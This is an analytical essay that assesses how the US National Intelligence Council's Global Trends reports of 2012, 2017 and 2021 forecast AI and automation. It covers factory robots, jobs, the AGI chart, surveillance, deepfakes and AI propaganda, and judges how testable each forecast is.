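# Artificial intelligence and automation in the US intelligence community's Global Trends reports of 2012, 2017 and 2021

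## The Global Trends series and how its forecasts can be judged

The National Intelligence Council (NIC), the US intelligence community's body for long-range analysis, published Global Trends, a series of public reports on how the world might change over the following 15 to 20 years. The NIC has served as a bridge between intelligence and policy since 1979, according to *Who We Are*, a web page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Most of its work stays secret. Its main products include the National Intelligence Estimates, which give the joint view of all the intelligence agencies. ODNI describes them as the community's most authoritative written assessments on national security.

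The National Intelligence Council (NIC) wrote in its foreword to the 2021 edition of *Global Trends* that the report gave the NIC's own perspective, not a coordinated view of the intelligence community or US policy. Any mistakes about artificial intelligence (AI) in the reports are therefore the NIC's, and do not show what the CIA or any other agency believed at the time.

The first edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2010* (1997), grew out of conferences that began in fall 1996. New editions followed about every four years, in step with presidential terms. An official release, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*, describes the intended reader as an "incoming or returning" administration. The seventh edition appeared in 2021, and the one due in 2025 never came out.

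### The reports of 2012, 2017 and 2021

*Global Trends 2030: Alternative Worlds*, which the National Intelligence Council (NIC) released in December 2012, sorts its material by how sure the NIC was. It names four megatrends, developments the NIC expected in any future: the empowerment of individuals, the diffusion of power among states and networks, demographic change, and rising demand for food, water and energy. It also lists six game-changers, variables whose course the NIC thought far less certain, and frames each as a question. The question about new technology, which covers robots and AI, is whether breakthroughs will come in time to raise productivity and ease the strains of population growth, urbanization and climate change. The report closes with four possible worlds: Stalled Engines (the United States turns inward and globalization stalls), Fusion (China and the United States cooperate),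 Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle (inequality explodes) and Nonstate World (cities, companies and other groups take the lead).

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) published the next report, *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress*, on January 9, 2017. Its title has no year because, as NIC chairman Gregory Treverton explained, a year conveys "a false precision". The NIC identified seven key trends up to 2035. It included automation and AI in the technology trend and warned that they threatened to change industries faster than economies could adjust. The report's three scenarios are Islands (long stagnation and a retreat from globalization), Orbits (rival powers with spheres of influence) and Communities (local governments and private groups take over much of governing).

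*Global Trends 2040*, subtitled *A More Contested World*, is dated March 2021, but ODNI released it on April 8 (Sewell, 2021, *ODNI Releases Global Trends Report, Forecasting Challenges Over Next Two Decades*). It has three layers. The first covers four structural forces: demographics, environment, economics and technology. The National Intelligence Council chose them partly because, according to the report's *Foreword*, it could project them "with a reasonable degree of confidence". The second covers "emerging dynamics", the ways in which societies, states and the international system respond, which are harder to foresee because they depend on human choices. The third consists of the five stories in *Scenarios for 2040*. In three of them, rivalry between the United States and China defines international relations. In the fourth, the world breaks into closed blocs, and in the fifth, an environmental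 catastrophe sets off a revolution from below.

The 2012 report treated technology as an open question, while the 2021 report treated it as one of the better-understood forces. The NIC committed itself more firmly to its technology statements in 2021, so it seems fair to hold those to a higher standard.

### Some terms

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. It does not require AI. A robot arm that repeats one programmed weld is automation, and much of what the National Intelligence Council (NIC) wrote about automation in 2012 concerns machines of that sort. *Structural Forces*, a chapter of the NIC's 2021 report, defines AI broadly as cognition and creative problem solving by machines. It distinguishes narrow AI, a system built for one specific task such as filtering spam, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed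 a human's capacity to understand and learn.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of text and can write, converse, program and reason. Most people first encountered one in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, twenty months after the date on the last Global Trends report.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The two are related, but a badly aligned system is still under control as long as somebody can switch it off.

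### Testing a document that disclaims prediction

In the 2012 report, the NIC called predicting the future "an impossible feat" and wrote that it was not trying to do so. The later editions carry similar notices. The forecasting researchers Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock thought such reports could still be tested. In an article excerpted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), they doubted that anyone can forecast much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead. They still wanted the NIC to attach explicit, testable probabilities to its possible futures, since even a small gain in accuracy could matter to national security.

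*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, questioned whether accuracy is the right measure at all. If a government acts on a forecast, the action may change the outcome and make a good warning look like a bad prediction. That is a real difficulty in judging statements about war or unemployment, where policy can prevent what the NIC feared. It is a much weaker defense for statements about what machines can do, because Global Trends is unlikely to have noticeably sped up or slowed down AI research.

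The disclaimers also cover the future as a whole, but the reports make many specific assertions of different kinds.

Some forecasts are flat statements that something "will" happen. In the 1997 edition, as The Washington Times (2012) recalled, the NIC wrote that the next 15 years would bring the transformation of North Korea and an end to military tension on the peninsula. That forecast was specific enough to check, and it was wrong. But a forecast that uses "will" can still be too vague to test. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, collected old forecasts to see how they had fared and found many of them too imprecise to score. One from 1964 had automation advancing by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asked how many services this required, and whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and at nothing else.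 The word "transform" is similarly imprecise in the NIC's statement in *Structural Forces* that AI "will transform almost all industries". Muehlhauser notes that a vague forecast can still be judged when every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer. He also points out that easy forecasts are more likely to come true. The NIC therefore earns little credit for a flat statement that was already true, or nearly so, when it was printed.

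Hedged statements are harder to judge. The standard example is the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the military put the odds of success at around thirty percent, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. US intelligence standards now tie seven expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability, as a chart in the National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018) shows. "Likely" is one of them, so a large batch of "likely" statements can be scored by how many came true, though a single miss proves nothing. "Could" and "may" are not on the scale and, read strictly, mean only that something is possible.

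*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) describes a technique for turning such language into numbers. Researchers ask several readers to write down the probability they think the text implies, then score the answers. Muehlhauser wants more validation before he relies on this technique, and the numbers depend on who the readers are. A more modest rule is enough here. A "could" sentence gets credit for raising a possibility with policymakers, and more if it explains how that possibility would come about, but none for timing or scale.

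Scenarios are fiction and need to be judged differently. In Orbits, a scenario from the 2017 report, a nuclear weapon is used in a conflict, and the fact that this has not happened since 2017 does not count against the NIC. Planners judge a scenario by whether it is plausible, internally consistent, relevant and challenging, according to *Polyscene* (2026), and they do not rank the scenarios in a set by likelihood. Where a scenario does contain a projection, it should be tested against the world its assumptions describe, as *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) argues for scenario models generally. The scenarios in a set are supposed to differ in structure, so it is a fault in the exercise if they all share an assumption that turns out to be wrong.

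The reports can also be judged by what the NIC left out. The Washington Times noted that the 1997 edition missed the financial crisis of 2008, and that in the edition of January 2001 the NIC expected attacks on American facilities abroad but mentioned neither al Qaeda nor an attack on US soil. The second omission seems worse. Horowitz told the paper that people inside and outside government had already noticed the growing threat from nonstate groups but lacked imagination. An omission counts against a Global Trends report if the subject was within its scope, if specialists were discussing it openly at the time, and if it later changed something the NIC had tried to forecast. Listing a danger without explaining how it would arise is only slightly better than leaving it out.

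As of December 2026, none of the three reports has reached the end of its forecast period. Fourteen of the 2012 report's roughly eighteen years have passed, about half of the 2017 report's twenty, and fewer than six of the 2021 report's nineteen. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 may already have come true but cannot yet have failed, while a forecast that machines will not be able to do something by then can be proved wrong at any time.

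### A worked example: robots and factory labor

In the 2012 report, the NIC wrote that advanced robots "could eliminate the need for human labor entirely in some manufacturing environments", and that total automation could become more cost-effective than moving production to developing countries. The wording in a table is blunter: robotics "will eliminate human labor in some applications". The use of both "could" and "will" within a page or so is a reason not to judge the forecast by its verb alone.

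A single production line running without workers by 2030 would make the hedged sentence true, because "some" sets no minimum. Readers could still dispute whether a technician who comes in to clear a jam counts as human labor, and whether an "environment" is a machining cell, a line or a whole plant. On the loosest reading, any cell that already ran unattended in 2012 made the sentence true on the day it was published.

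It is much harder to say what would make the sentence wrong. If every factory in the world still had people on the floor in 2030, the NIC could reply that robots were able to replace them but companies chose not to do so. The sentence is therefore nearly untestable as a forecast of whether and when robots will replace factory workers.

The remark about cost is more useful because readers can compare the cost of making the same product in an automated plant at home and in a low-wage plant abroad, and can check whether companies have moved work back. If automated plants stayed more expensive in every major industry through 2030, the NIC's reasoning would have been mistaken, even though a claim about what "could" happen would technically not be false. A properly testable version, which the NIC did not write, might give a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2030 at least one in twenty US electronics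 plants will run a full night shift with no workers on the factory floor.

In the same discussion, by contrast, the NIC wrote that robots for health care and elder care would become more autonomous but that they "will be able to perform only specialized functions". This forecast sets a limit without hedging, so a single care robot on the market before 2030 that could do most of what a human aide does would refute it.

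### The review of the first four editions

Before starting on the 2012 report, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) commissioned an academic study of the four earlier editions and printed a summary, *Track Record of Global Trends Works*. The reviewers found that the series got the direction of change right ("China up, Russia down"), but that the four reports read together left a strong impression of "underestimation of the rates of change". China's power, for example, had consistently grown faster than the NIC expected. The reviewers also asked for more thought about second- and third-order consequences and more attention to crises and sudden breaks, since the word "trends" suggests continuity.

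Outsiders could not check the NIC's review of its earlier forecasts when the 2012 report appeared because, as the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030* observed, the full study was not available. The NIC printed a general impression rather than a count of hits and misses, and its main example is the rise of one country. Some of the early errors were in the opposite direction, such as the expectation that North Korea would change far more than it did. The Washington Times reported that the 1997 edition also said the erosion of Moscow's central authority would not be easy to reverse, which seems inconsistent with the reviewers' praise for "Russia down". In 2001, at the end of a boom, the NIC expected the world economy of 2015 to return to the growth rates of the 1960s.

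Horowitz told the newspaper that forecasters take the conventional wisdom of the day and extend it. That explanation fits more of these cases than "too slow" does, because extending the conventional wisdom understates change when a trend is accelerating and overstates it when the trend is about to stop.

None of the reviewers' printed examples concerns technology. Studies of technology forecasts elsewhere report mixed results. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites one study in which only 14 percent of forecasts looking 11 years or more ahead succeeded. It also cites a study of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000, in which about 80 percent of those on computers and communication proved correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Much of the gap between 14 and 80 percent probably comes from differences in how hard the questions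 were and how strictly the answers were graded.

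## The 2012 report: robots in factories and AI as a tool for big data

The term "artificial intelligence" occurs once in the 2012 report, in a paragraph about how organizations might cope with large amounts of data, while robots get several pages. The National Intelligence Council put robots under manufacturing and AI under information technology.

The 2012 report has a separate section on disruptive technologies, "The Impact of New Technologies". For this section, the NIC consulted scientists at NASA and at the Sandia and Oak Ridge national laboratories, as well as entrepreneurs and consultants in Silicon Valley and Santa Fe. Google and Facebook hosted meetings to review the draft, as did Numenta, a small company that was trying to build machine intelligence modeled on the brain.

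The chapter covers four "arenas": information technology, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health. Summary tables divide these into thirteen technologies, from genetically modified crops to 3D printing. AI is not among them, probably partly because the NIC looked to technology for solutions to problems it already expected. Five of the thirteen concern food, water or energy. AI was not the answer to any one of those problems, so it had no obvious place in the list.

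### AI as a remedy for too much data

AI comes up under "data solutions", the NIC's name for ways to store large data sets and extract useful information from them. Large retailers were already combining customers' spending, credit histories, web browsing and social media posts to target advertisements. Government agencies held some of the largest and messiest collections. But according to the NIC, organizations were gathering data much faster than they were learning to use it.

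The NIC wrote that AI, data visualization and working practices would ideally improve until people got "the right information at the right time" without being overwhelmed by the rest. AI in this passage is a kind of filter, and only one of three parts of the remedy for information overload. The NIC called both the speed of this development and whether it would happen at all "highly uncertain", so almost nothing could have proved the forecast wrong.

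A few other passages come closer to what AI later became. The NIC thought better data processing could allow "more intuitive and humanlike interaction with computers" and make predictive models much more accurate. It listed image recognition, language translation and natural language processing (how computers handle ordinary human language) among the features internet companies already provided, alongside web search and targeted advertising, but it did not forecast how good any of them would become. It did make a short forecast about quantum computing, calling it a "wild card" that could begin to have an impact by 2030.

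The most farsighted passage, in the chapter on governance, concerns bots, programs that run automated tasks on the internet. In 2012 they were best known as tools for hackers. The NIC wrote that bots could become as common online as robots were in industry and that, combined with massive data, they "could manage complex and persistent tasks" for individuals and groups. That closely describes today's AI agents. The NIC did not explain how bots would become able to do this, and the idea does not come up again in the technology chapter.

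The NIC expected new communications technologies to give both authoritarian and democratic governments an unprecedented ability to monitor their citizens. It thought authoritarian governments would probably use big data to control their opponents. Phones full of sensors would make it possible to track nearly all electronic communication in fine detail, and cheap storage would preserve nearly all data indefinitely. In democracies, fear of an "Orwellian surveillance state" might lead citizens to demand limits. The NIC left open whether governments or connected citizens would gain more from these technologies.

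While the NIC was finishing the report, a result in image recognition changed the direction of AI research. In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their entry, later known as AlexNet, was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. The researchers trained it on about 1.2 million labeled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games.

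The NIC hoped that AI would help people cope with too much data, but AlexNet worked because it had a large amount of data. In the governance chapter, the NIC projected that the cost of computer memory would drop 95 percent and that storage would fall to one hundredth of its 2012 price, but it did not foresee what researchers could build with cheaper memory and storage.

It would be unfair to blame the NIC for overlooking AlexNet. The report's foreword gives visitor figures for the NIC's blog as of mid-October, so the text was nearly done when the competition results came out, and few people outside computer vision immediately saw why they mattered. The report's thin treatment of AI in general is harder to excuse, because IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and Apple had put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone later that year.

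General caution does not explain it either. In the part on health, the NIC considered retinal implants that would let people see at night, drugs that would improve learning, and brain-machine links that could give people "superhuman" abilities. It also warned of a society split between enhanced and unenhanced people.

### Robots inside and outside the factory

More than 1.2 million industrial robots were in daily operation when the report came out. Other robots vacuumed homes and carried supplies around hospitals, and the US military used some on battlefields. According to the NIC, robots had better sensory and mechanical abilities than humans, which made them ideal for routine tasks. This claim is too sweeping, because a robot of 2012 could measure a part more precisely than a person but would have struggled to find a cup on a cluttered table.

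The NIC argued that the distinction between industrial and other robots was beginning to blur as developers extended what robots could do. It said robots' "cognitive abilities" still needed a lot of work, but many of the building blocks for "highly disruptive systems" could be in place by 2030.

The NIC thought robots could do repetitive factory tasks quickly, with little waste and lower wage bills, but that their price was the main obstacle to wider use. Manufacturers might lease out the expensive models, though the price per unit would still have to fall significantly before robots spread widely. If it fell far enough, some factories could do without workers altogether, and companies in rich countries would have less reason to move production abroad. Even in developing countries, robots might replace some manual workers in sectors such as electronics and hold down wages. The NIC also expected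 the new manufacturing technologies to make Asian manufacturers more competitive. The two forecasts are compatible, since a company can profit from robots while its workers' wages stay low.

The NIC named robots' lack of intelligence as the biggest constraint on their use outside factories. Researchers still had to get robots to understand their surroundings, cope with unexpected events and deal with people. Engineers can avoid most of these difficulties in a factory by making every part arrive in the same place at the same angle, but they can't control a hospital ward or an old person's kitchen that way.

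The National Intelligence Council expected care robots to perform only specialized functions, such as surgical support or certain tasks of daily living. It also expected them to interact with people and to make the most difference in countries like Japan and South Korea.

If intelligence was the main obstacle for these robots, the forecast about care robots depended on how fast AI would improve, which the NIC never forecast. The one sentence on AI comes three pages earlier, under big data, and nothing connects it to the robots. This seems to me the chapter's most serious weakness, because a reader could not have worked out from the report that progress in software might change what robots could do.

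The NIC also thought that hobbyists and small developers might use off-the-shelf parts to build new robots, "some with potentially dangerous capabilities". It expected robots outside industry to face unprecedented media scrutiny, and thought the public's reaction could affect their development.

The 2012 report gives 3D printing, which builds an object one layer at a time, about as much space as robots. The NIC thought it could replace some conventional mass production by 2030, especially for short runs and customized goods, and reduce the need for some manufacturing jobs in many parts of the world. Quality and price limited its use. A $500 printer made novelties, while a machine that made good metal parts could cost $1 million.

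### Jobs, wages and aging

The report gives two different accounts of how quickly machines would affect employment. In the technology chapter, the NIC wrote that "any transition may be relatively slow" compared with existing trends. In the chapter on the world economy, it wrote that robotics and other advanced manufacturing technologies were "likely to eliminate many jobs in the short-to-medium term". The two statements are just about compatible, since even a slow change in a very large economy destroys many jobs. But the first gives policymakers much less reason to treat retraining workers as urgent than the second does.

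The NIC expected automation to hurt low- and semi-skilled manufacturing workers in rich countries. It compared the effect to that of outsourcing and thought automation would widen inequality. But it seems to have worried more about competition from other people. It cited an Oxford Economics estimate that another billion workers from developing countries would join the global labor pool over the next several decades. It also saw growing pressure on "once-safe high-end employment", but it expected that pressure to come from skilled workers in countries such as China, and its argument did not involve software that could do office work.

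The report also presents automation as a form of relief for countries with shrinking working-age populations. The NIC projected that between 2010 and 2030 the number of people aged 15 to 65 would fall from 54 million to 47 million in Germany and from 81.5 million to 68.7 million in Japan. Growth in such countries would have to come from higher productivity. The NIC called it a "critical question" whether technology could raise productivity enough to prevent a long-term slowdown, but did not answer it.

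The NIC seems to have expected robots to replace little human labor overall. In the chapter on migration, it forecast soaring demand for both unskilled and skilled workers, partly because cities in the developing world would need so much construction. It also thought China might bring in many more foreign workers to look after its old people.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT had already made a bolder argument about machines and jobs in *Race Against the Machine* (2011). They pointed out that computers had begun to drive cars, translate text and answer quiz questions, all tasks that people had recently thought computers couldn't do. They argued that digital technology was improving faster than workers and companies could adapt, so productivity kept rising while the typical worker's income stagnated. Their remedies included better education and new kinds of business that combined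 people with machines.

The NIC knew about this debate, as its public blog had hosted a discussion, moderated by Steve Weber, on whether robotics and similar technologies would create "a New Unemployable Underclass". Little of that concern reached the final report. The NIC mentioned that median household income in the United States had declined since 1999, but it listed this as an American weakness, alongside expensive health care and mediocre schools, and did not connect it to computers. Some economists would have supported its caution about speed. Robert Gordon, for example, argued in 2012 that the great age of innovation was largely over. The report's narrow focus on factory machines is harder to defend, since the examples in *Race Against the Machine* were mostly software.

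### Cars, drones and tractors

The NIC distinguished remote vehicles, which a person steers from a distance, from autonomous ones, which steer themselves using sensors, satellite navigation and control software. In 2012 both kinds operated mostly in the military or in remote places such as mines, where companies used them to improve safety and make up for a shortage of skilled labor.

The NIC wrote that self-driving cars "could begin to address" congestion, and could also reduce accidents and let commuters work on the way to the office. "Could begin" is very cautious wording for a forecast covering 18 years. The NIC noted that the cars then being tested on public roads still needed an attentive driver who could take the wheel at any moment. The key problem was whether autonomous vehicles could operate safely and reliably in populated areas, and the public might also be slow to accept them.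 The NIC gave no date for driverless cars and did not discuss what would happen to people who drive for a living.

Its forecast for drones is firmer in places. In the text, drones "could be in common use" by 2030 to monitor conflicts, enforce no-fly zones and survey borders, but in the summary table they "will routinely" monitor conflicts. Cheap drones with cameras might also inspect power lines, help farmers and search for minerals. The NIC warned that terrorists could use civilian drones to deliver explosives or unconventional weapons. It wrote less about how the armies of smaller states might use them.

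The report's only automation forecast with a clear near-term date is about farming. The NIC wrote that within five to ten years (2017 to 2022), autonomous tractors "probably will begin to take on a full range of roles" on large farms, which would start to resemble automated factories. It added that the machines could become small enough for small fields in ten to fifteen years. The key question for the NIC was whether farmers in poor countries would ever be able to afford them. The word "probably" and the date make the forecast for large farms easier to check than anything the NIC wrote about cars, although "begin" is vague.

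### Robots at war

The NIC expected the US military to use more robots to keep soldiers out of the most dangerous situations and to reduce the number of troops needed for certain operations. Robots that commanders could deploy quickly would also help in a more fragmented world with more demands on the armed forces.

These remarks are in the technology chapter. The chapter on conflict, where one would expect to find them developed, has almost nothing on the subject. There the NIC described five military competitions that would shape future wars:

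- US efforts to send forces into East Asia, against China's efforts to keep them out
- a smaller role for nuclear weapons in US strategy, against a larger one in Russia's
- superior information, against an enemy's attempts to deny it
- regular armies, against irregular fighters
- missile defenses, against missiles

The list omits autonomous weapons, and the NIC did not discuss whether a machine might one day choose its own targets. The pages on cyberwar describe viruses, worms and phishing, but not software that looks for weaknesses by itself.

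Much of this thinking came from an older idea, the "Revolution in Military Affairs", which held that sensors, computer networks and precision weapons were transforming war. *Alternative Worlds*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, praised a Pentagon office under Andrew Marshall for being ahead of others in its thinking by exploring that concept. By 2012, however, strategists had been discussing it for about twenty years.

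### Four worlds and eight black swans

Each of the report's four scenarios comes with a summary of the part technology plays in it.

| Scenario | Role of technology |
|---|---|
| Stalled Engines | Slow technical progress delays the shale gas boom; IT connections later help to preserve globalization |
| Fusion | Rapid growth of scientific knowledge supports cooperation and relieves shortages of resources |
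| Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle | US shale energy hurts oil exporters; governments worry that individuals have too much power and restrict internet freedom |
| Nonstate World | Social media, mobile communications and big data help companies, charities and cities work together |

AI drives none of the report's scenarios. In the Fusion scenario, the leaders of China and the United States set off a "global technological revolution". The report's examples are new materials for storing energy, decentralized power systems for villages and a green revolution in farming.

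Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle, the scenario about inequality, is the most surprising case, because the NIC had argued earlier in the report that robots could make factory workers redundant and widen inequality. The NIC told the scenario through a fictional essay by a Marxist who sees class struggle everywhere. Yet in his account American workers are fairly content, because cheap shale gas has brought manufacturing back from Asia. Robots appear in his essay only as drones, which revolutionary groups have acquired along with cyberweapons and bioweapons.

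The four scenarios differ on whether the great powers cooperate, how fast economies grow and who governs, but in all of them AI makes no noticeable difference to the world by 2030. A government that prepared for all four would still have been unprepared for a rapid advance in AI.

AI is also missing from the NIC's eight "black swans", events that would cause disruption on a large scale:

- a severe pandemic
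- much faster climate change
- a collapse of the euro or the European Union
- a democratic or collapsed China
- a reformed Iran
- nuclear war, or an attack with cyberweapons or weapons of mass destruction
- solar storms that knock out satellites and power grids
- a sudden US withdrawal from the world

This omission is easier to defend than the one in the scenarios, because the NIC defined black swans as discrete events, and a technology that improves over many years is not an event. A serious accident with an AI system would be one, but the NIC did not consider such an accident anywhere in the report, nor the possibility that people might lose control of AI.

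### Reactions to the technology chapter

The NIC discussed a draft of the report with experts in nearly 20 countries and printed a summary of their comments. Many found the draft too optimistic about the progress that technology and the growing power of individuals would bring. One was puzzled by its favorable view of the internet, which could also spread "crazy cults". These critics were concerned with what people would do with technology, and their comments gave the NIC no reason to expect faster advances in machines.

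After publication, attention went mostly to the balance of power. ODNI (2012) announced the report on December 10 with a headline about the end of the "unipolar moment", the period in which the United States had no rival. Four days later AsianScientist, a science news site, led its story with the National Intelligence Council's (NIC) forecast that the "technological center of gravity" would shift to Asia. The NIC based that forecast on the growth of Asian markets and companies, and said the speed of the shift would depend on whether developing countries could offer risk capital and protect intellectual property.

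## The 2021 report: AI as a structural force and a prize in US-China rivalry

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) only once in its 2012 report. *Global Trends 2040* (2021) mentions it in the chapters on population, the economy, technology, society, government and international relations, and in two of the five scenarios. The main discussion is in the technology chapter, the last of four on structural forces. There the NIC identified three fields that might transform the world by 2040, which it chose after consulting technology leaders. It listed AI first, ahead of biotechnology and new materials and manufacturing.

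The NIC counted technology among the forces it could project with reasonable confidence. Yet the chapter opens by warning that timelines are uncertain and that the path from basic science to a transformative product is hard to see. The NIC still gave figures for other technologies, including 64 billion connected devices by 2025 and biotechnology affecting perhaps 20 percent of the world's economic activity by 2040. It gave no such figure for AI's capabilities in any year.

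The 2021 report listed benefits that AI, combined with other technologies, "will" bring by 2040: better health care, safer transport, personalized education, improved software for everyday tasks and larger harvests. Some of this was already happening. Gmail, for example, had offered suggestions for completing users' sentences since 2018.

### The definitions and the AGI chart

The NIC defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two different ways on the same page. In the main text, AGI may "match or exceed" a human's capacity to understand and learn, but in the chart caption it may only "match" that capacity. The difference matters because people would find it much easier to check a machine that equaled them than one that surpassed them.

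The chart, "Trajectory of Artificial Intelligence", plots "machine intelligence", without units, against the years 1970 to 2060. It labels narrow AI "perform one specific task" and gives six examples: airplane autopilots, antilock brakes, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. AGI appears beyond them, with the note "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

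Some of the examples don't fit the NIC's own definition of AI, which requires creative problem solving. An antilock brake, for instance, measures how fast each wheel is turning and eases the pressure when one is about to lock, which few people would call creative.

The chart also has only two categories, one for machines that do a single task and one for machines that can match a person generally. A system that did hundreds of different tasks, some well and some badly, would fit neither. A reader could easily conclude that AI would stay narrow until AGI arrived, and that there was no need to plan for anything in between.

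The note about AGI is empty as a forecast. Its time axis runs 20 years past the report's horizon, so the NIC did not say whether AGI was more likely before 2040 or after. The NIC may have been honestly uncertain, but it could still have asked what AGI would mean for jobs, armies or governments if it arrived, and it did not. Apart from the definition and the chart, the closest it came was the phrase "runaway AI" in a list of existential risks.

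### Jobs and productivity

The chapter has five short sections on AI. In the first, "Industry and Labor Transformed", the NIC wrote that AI would transform almost all industries, creating some fields of work and eliminating others. It expected "human-machine teaming", in which people and AI systems share a task, to become common, and wrote that governments and companies would need to retrain workers. The section covers little else, and the supporting figures are in the economics chapter.

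In the 2021 report, the National Intelligence Council based its forecast of how automation would spread mainly on demography. If retirement ages stayed the same, the population aged 15 to 64 would shrink over two decades by 23 percent in South Korea, 19 percent in Japan, 17 percent in southern Europe, 13 percent in Germany and 11 percent in China. Companies in these places would need to replace or assist their aging workers, so automation "almost certainly" would spread quickly there, through both ordinary industrial robots and AI. It would spread more slowly where it had no cost advantage over low-skilled labor. But at the same level of automation, countries with growing workforces would probably see more lost jobs or more pressure on wages.

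The NIC was fairly optimistic about automation's overall effect on jobs. It cited studies projecting that automation would eliminate 9 percent of existing jobs within 15 to 20 years and radically change about a third, but it thought new technologies would probably create more jobs than they destroyed, "judging from past episodes". It also cited a World Economic Forum estimate that automation would create 97 million jobs and displace 85 million by 2025.

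This is weak support for a claim about 20 years. The World Economic Forum's estimate, published in October 2020, covered only the next five years. The Forum also wrote that these jobs "may" appear and disappear, but the NIC wrote "will have created". The argument from past episodes is better, but it works only if AI affects labor as earlier machines did.

The NIC recognized that this was the crux and gave it a box with the title "Could 2040 be jobless?" The box contains three possibilities:

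- AI follows earlier waves of innovation and creates more jobs than it destroys over time, which the NIC thought likely.
- Employment falls at first, because old jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.
- Machines improve so rapidly that the disruption never settles down and job losses persist, as some economists feared.

The NIC didn't explain how the third possibility would work. Presumably the danger is that workers retrain for a new occupation and find that it has been automated too. If so, the retraining the NIC recommended in the technology chapter would help much less.

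The economics chapter also considers automation of jobs much further up the income scale than the 2012 report did. The NIC wrote that over the previous two decades automation had mostly replaced middle-skill workers such as machine operators, metal workers and office clerks, but that it might increasingly affect doctors, lawyers, engineers and university faculty. It gave driving a car and diagnosing a disease as examples of tasks that had once seemed to need a human and that machines could already do or might do within a decade. Its examples do not include writing or programming. In the demographics chapter, which is more reassuring, the NIC expected most high-skill workers to keep benefiting from technology at work, even if AI reduced the earnings of some.

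In a second box, the NIC considered whether AI could raise productivity. Growth in output per worker had slowed in most economies for two decades despite large advances in technology. The NIC thought AI might reverse this, though perhaps with a delay, as happened with electricity and information technology. It cited one study estimating that AI would add 1.2 percent a year to the world's output if 70 percent of companies adopted some form of it by 2030. Over ten years, that would compound to about 13 percent.

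These gains matter in the report because the NIC expected governments to be short of money. Countries that got a productivity boost from AI could provide more services, reduce their debts and pay some of the costs of an aging population. A few poorer ones might also escape the "middle-income trap", in which growth stalls before a country becomes rich. The NIC expected the gains to be uneven between and within countries.

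### Data, surveillance and propaganda

Under "Data Will Be King", the National Intelligence Council wrote that organizations that depended on AI would need massive amounts of data to compete. It expected those already investing in collecting, classifying, storing and selling data to have the advantage, and control of data to become a source of conflict. This follows from the idea of narrow AI. If each system learns one task from examples of that task, the hospital chain with the most scans or the police force with the most photographs would have a head start that outsiders can't easily copy.

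Under the next heading, "Security and Privacy Reimagined", the NIC expected individuals to give up more personal information in return for access to applications, while tracking became ubiquitous. Elsewhere in the chapter, it wrote that privacy and anonymity "may effectively disappear", either because people chose to give them up or because governments required it. Cameras in public places would feed AI systems that monitored people, vehicles and infrastructure. Crimes that these systems could detect would become rarer, but new crimes and new forms of discrimination might arise.

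The National Intelligence Council thought AI surveillance could help all kinds of government but was particularly dangerous under authoritarian ones. In the chapter on the state, it called the technology a "double-edged sword" that can reduce crime but also repress a population. By 2018, at least 74 countries had adopted AI surveillance, which both Chinese and Western companies supplied. *International*, a chapter on relations between states, added that China could export surveillance systems to prop up friendly governments, earn money, collect data and gain leverage over its clients.

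This is one of the more solid parts of the report, because the NIC described who would buy the technology and why, and included a count of countries that later readers can compare with newer figures. It also required less progress in AI than any other part, since facial recognition already worked well enough in 2021 for police forces to use it, and the forecast depended only on wider adoption.

The NIC first mentioned deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI, under the privacy heading, where it said companies and other organizations would use them to "improve tailored marketing or advance a particular narrative". Later in the chapter, it warned that synthetic media produced in real time could destabilize societies at a scale and speed far beyond the disinformation of 2021. In the chapter on society, it added that AI and wider internet access could erode public trust as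 people struggled to tell what was real.

The National Intelligence Council's 2021 report includes a box on "AI-powered propaganda" in its international chapter. Governments and private groups could already use data on consumer behavior to target small audiences, the NIC wrote, but with AI they might tailor messages to very large audiences, anticipate people's reactions and adjust the wording almost immediately. Without regulation, public relations firms could sell disinformation as a routine service. The NIC named China and Russia as likely to use new technology in this way.

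The passage describes much of what a language model can do for a propagandist, but it focuses on using data to choose the right message for each person. The NIC didn't consider that a machine might write the messages, at almost no cost, or carry on a conversation with each reader.

### Opaque decisions and faster wars

The fourth heading, "Ethics of Autonomy", concerns what part, "if any", people will have in decisions that AI makes. The National Intelligence Council expected countries to disagree about the ethics. It wrote that the opacity of AI decisions raised the risk of unintended bias, discrimination, unexpected outcomes and deliberate misdirection. To counter this, it suggested that countries cooperate on AI with transparent decision processes.

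The NIC did not explain why AI decisions are opaque, which makes the remedy sound easier than it is. The leading AI systems of 2021 were neural networks, and their developers could inspect every number in a network and still not know why it rejected a particular loan application. Making such a system transparent was an unsolved research problem, and governments could not solve it just by agreeing that they wanted transparency.

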